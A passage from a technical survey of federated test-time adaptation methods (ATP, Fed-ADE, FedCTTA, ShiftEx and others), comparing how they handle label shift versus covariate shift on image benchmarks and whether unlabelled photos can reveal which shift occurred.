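When both shifts occur, adapting both kinds of module helps more than adapting either alone. In the combined test, adapting only the trained weights raised accuracy by 4.4 points, adapting only the statistics raised it by 1.1, and adapting both raised it by 9.4. Bao and colleagues also tested ATP on PACS, a collection of photos, cartoons, sketches and art images, with uneven class mixes added. ATP-online raised accuracy on the art images from 71.6% to 83.5% after learning its adaptation rates on the photos, cartoons and sketches.

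ATP assumes that new clients differ from the global data in the same way as the source clients did. It does not work out which shift a new client has, and it does badly if the assumption is wrong. Rates learned on corrupted clients lowered accuracy under label shift from 73.0% to 65.1%. Rates learned under label shift lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 68.0%. Learning the rates on clients with both shifts is safer. With those rates, accuracy was 72.7% under feature shift alone and 78.9% under label shift alone, each only one point below the accuracy with rates learned for that shift.

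These results are for a global model and new clients, so they don't show whether ATP would repair a personalised model whose owner's photos have changed. A federation could try to learn rates for personalised models, but the source clients would need labelled examples of how their own data change over time. ATP-online also adapts slowly to a late change, because after 50 batches of the owner's usual photos, the first batch of new ones makes up only 2% of the average direction.

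### Fed-ADE: adapting faster when the data change

Fed-ADE, by Park and colleagues, lets each client keep training after deployment, using a loss based on an estimate of its new class mix. Its new element is a learning rate that depends on how much the data seem to be changing. A client first averages its predicted probabilities over the current batch, giving a vector qₜ, and compares this with the previous batch:

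S₁ = 1 − cos(qₜ₋₁, qₜ).

It then does the same with zₜ, the average of its feature vectors after scaling each to length 1:

S₂ = ½ · (1 − cos(zₜ₋₁, zₜ)).

The learning rate is

η = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · ½ · (S₁ + S₂).

Suppose the average prediction changes from 80% dog and 20% cat to 20% dog and 80% cat, so S₁ is 0.53. Suppose also that the feature averages have a cosine of 0.9, so S₂ is 0.05. The combined signal is 0.29. With Park and colleagues' learning rate limits of 0.000005 and 0.0001, the learning rate is about 0.000033, over six times the minimum.

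The rule compares consecutive batches, so it measures how fast the data are changing rather than how far they are from the training data. If an owner moves abroad, the learning rate rises for the first batch of new photos and then falls again, even if the model has barely begun to adapt.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 clients for 100 time steps. The table shows average percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 while either the class mix or the corruption severity changed steadily.

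| Learning rate | Label shift | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Fixed, medium | 70.8 | 63.9 |
| Fixed, high | 63.8 | 40.6 |
| From predictions only (S₁) | 73.1 | 64.0 |
| From features only (S₂) | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| From both (Fed-ADE) | 73.8 | 64.4 |

The rule scored 3.0 points higher than the medium fixed rate under label shift and 0.5 points higher under corruption. Its main benefit may be that it removes the need to find a good fixed rate, since a bad one can lower the score by more than 20 points. When the class mix switched abruptly between two states, the low fixed rate scored 72.8% and Fed-ADE 72.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

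The best method from outside Park and colleagues' framework scored 45.7% in the same corruption test, much lower than Fed-ADE. But the fixed-rate versions of Fed-ADE did nearly as well as the full method, so the learning-rate rule explains little of that lead. The main comparison also doesn't include an unadapted model, so it doesn't show whether training on a loss designed for label shift helped with corrupted images at all.

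Fed-ADE averages two signals to set the learning rate, so a change in class mix and a change in appearance can produce the same rate. It also computes the gradient from the same loss in either case. It therefore adjusts how fast a client adapts, but does not choose a different remedy for each shift.

### Sharing adapted models between clients

A client with only ten new photos gets poor estimates of its feature statistics. *FedCTTA* (Rajib, Iftee and colleagues, 2025) lets clients with similar photos help each other by sharing their adapted models. Each client first adapts alone, either by updating its normalisation layers or by adjusting all its weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. The server then runs every client's model on the same images of random noise and compares the average logits. Client i's new model is a weighted average of the clients' models, in which client j's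 weight is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between the average logits of i and j. The clients share neither photos nor feature vectors.

The results below show accuracy, in per cent, for 20 clients on CIFAR-10-C that update their normalisation layers on batches of ten images. In the first column, the clients fall into four groups with different corruptions at any one time. In the second, all the clients have the same corruption.

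| Method | Four groups | All clients alike |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Each client adapts alone | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Plain average of all adapted models | 61.5 | 67.4 |
| FedCTTA | 66.5 | 67.8 |

Averaging all clients' models helped when they shared the same corruption and hurt when they didn't, while FedCTTA helped in both cases. Its gain over adapting alone was larger on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.4% with four groups. But these tests vary only the corruption. Since FedCTTA's local step is either BN-adapt or entropy minimisation, a change in class mix could distort it in the same way. Averaging across similar clients might dilute the error if they photograph different animals, or preserve it if they all photograph the same ones.

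ShiftEx, the mixture-of-experts method that Bhope and colleagues published in June 2025, treats the two shifts separately. Each client divides its data into time windows and compares each window with the one before. For covariate shift, it uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much less similar feature vectors are across windows than within them. For label shift, it compares class counts.

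In ShiftEx, the server identifies clients whose data have shifted and groups them by the features of their data. If a group's data resemble those used to train an existing model, or expert, its clients receive that expert and train it further. Otherwise, they train a new one together. The server picks training participants so that the classes stay balanced, and merges experts that become nearly identical. Very small groups fine-tune on their own. Across five data sets, ShiftEx was 5.5 to 12.9 points more accurate than existing federated methods.

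ShiftEx can count classes because its clients have labels for their new data, but a photo app usually lacks such labels. Even with labels, ShiftEx's two measures do not fully separate the shifts. MMD compares all the features in two windows, so it will also detect a covariate shift when a phone's photos change from mostly dogs to mostly cats. Comparing dogs only with dogs and cats only with cats would avoid this.

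In *Federated Nested Learning* (2026), clients jointly learn how a model should update itself during use so that it adapts quickly to unfamiliar data, an idea close to ATP's. *FedRAPP* (October 2026) brings test-time prompt tuning to federations. Changing only the prompt takes fewer resources than updating a large model's weights and avoids the risk that the model forgets what it knew. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that all the test images arrive on one machine. One of them, TPT, lowers entropy much as MEMO does, so it too could adapt wrongly when a prompt produces overconfident predictions.

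### Whether unlabelled photos reveal the kind of shift

No method can always identify the shift from unlabelled photos, because label shift and covariate shift can produce exactly the same photos, as in the earlier example with dogs' and cats' ears. A method can tell them apart only by assuming something about how appearance changes.

With such an assumption, the spread of the features can help distinguish the two shifts. In the one-feature example, the mean rose to 0.67 either because there were more cats or because of a new camera. More cats would lower the feature's variance from 1.64 to 1.20, while the camera would leave it at 1.64. With 20 photos, the measured variance has a standard error of about 0.4, nearly as large as the difference, so one batch cannot show which shift occurred. With 200 photos, the standard error is about 0.13, which is usually small enough. But a camera that also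 reduced contrast could lower the variance by the same amount as more cats would.

General shift detectors have a related limit. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron, which works with fewer than 100 samples. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree on the new data. If they can easily disagree, the new data probably lie outside the range where the model's training determines the answer. In principle this could distinguish severe corruption from a new mix of familiar animals, since photos of familiar animals stay within that range. But the phone's first hedgehog photos would probably trigger the detector too, and the remedy for those is the global model, not new normalisation statistics.

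Mistaking either shift for the other is harmful. Fenoglio and colleagues warn that adaptation without labels is often unstable, and that methods that compare images with one another can fail on small or unbalanced batches. Some methods therefore try to handle both shifts without identifying which is present. One way is to learn ATP's rates on clients with both shifts. Another is to re-estimate statistics only where the class mix matters least, as in the early layers. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) combines adaptation to new images with an extra component that adjusts the model for the class mix. This component needs its own training stage before deployment, and according to the paper, controlling the bias in the batch statistics is also crucial.

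A few labels would help much more than additional unlabelled photos. In the one-feature example, the owner could label 20 randomly chosen photos. About 10 would show cats if the camera had changed, and about 17 if the class mix had changed. From that count, the phone could choose the right remedy more than nine times out of ten.
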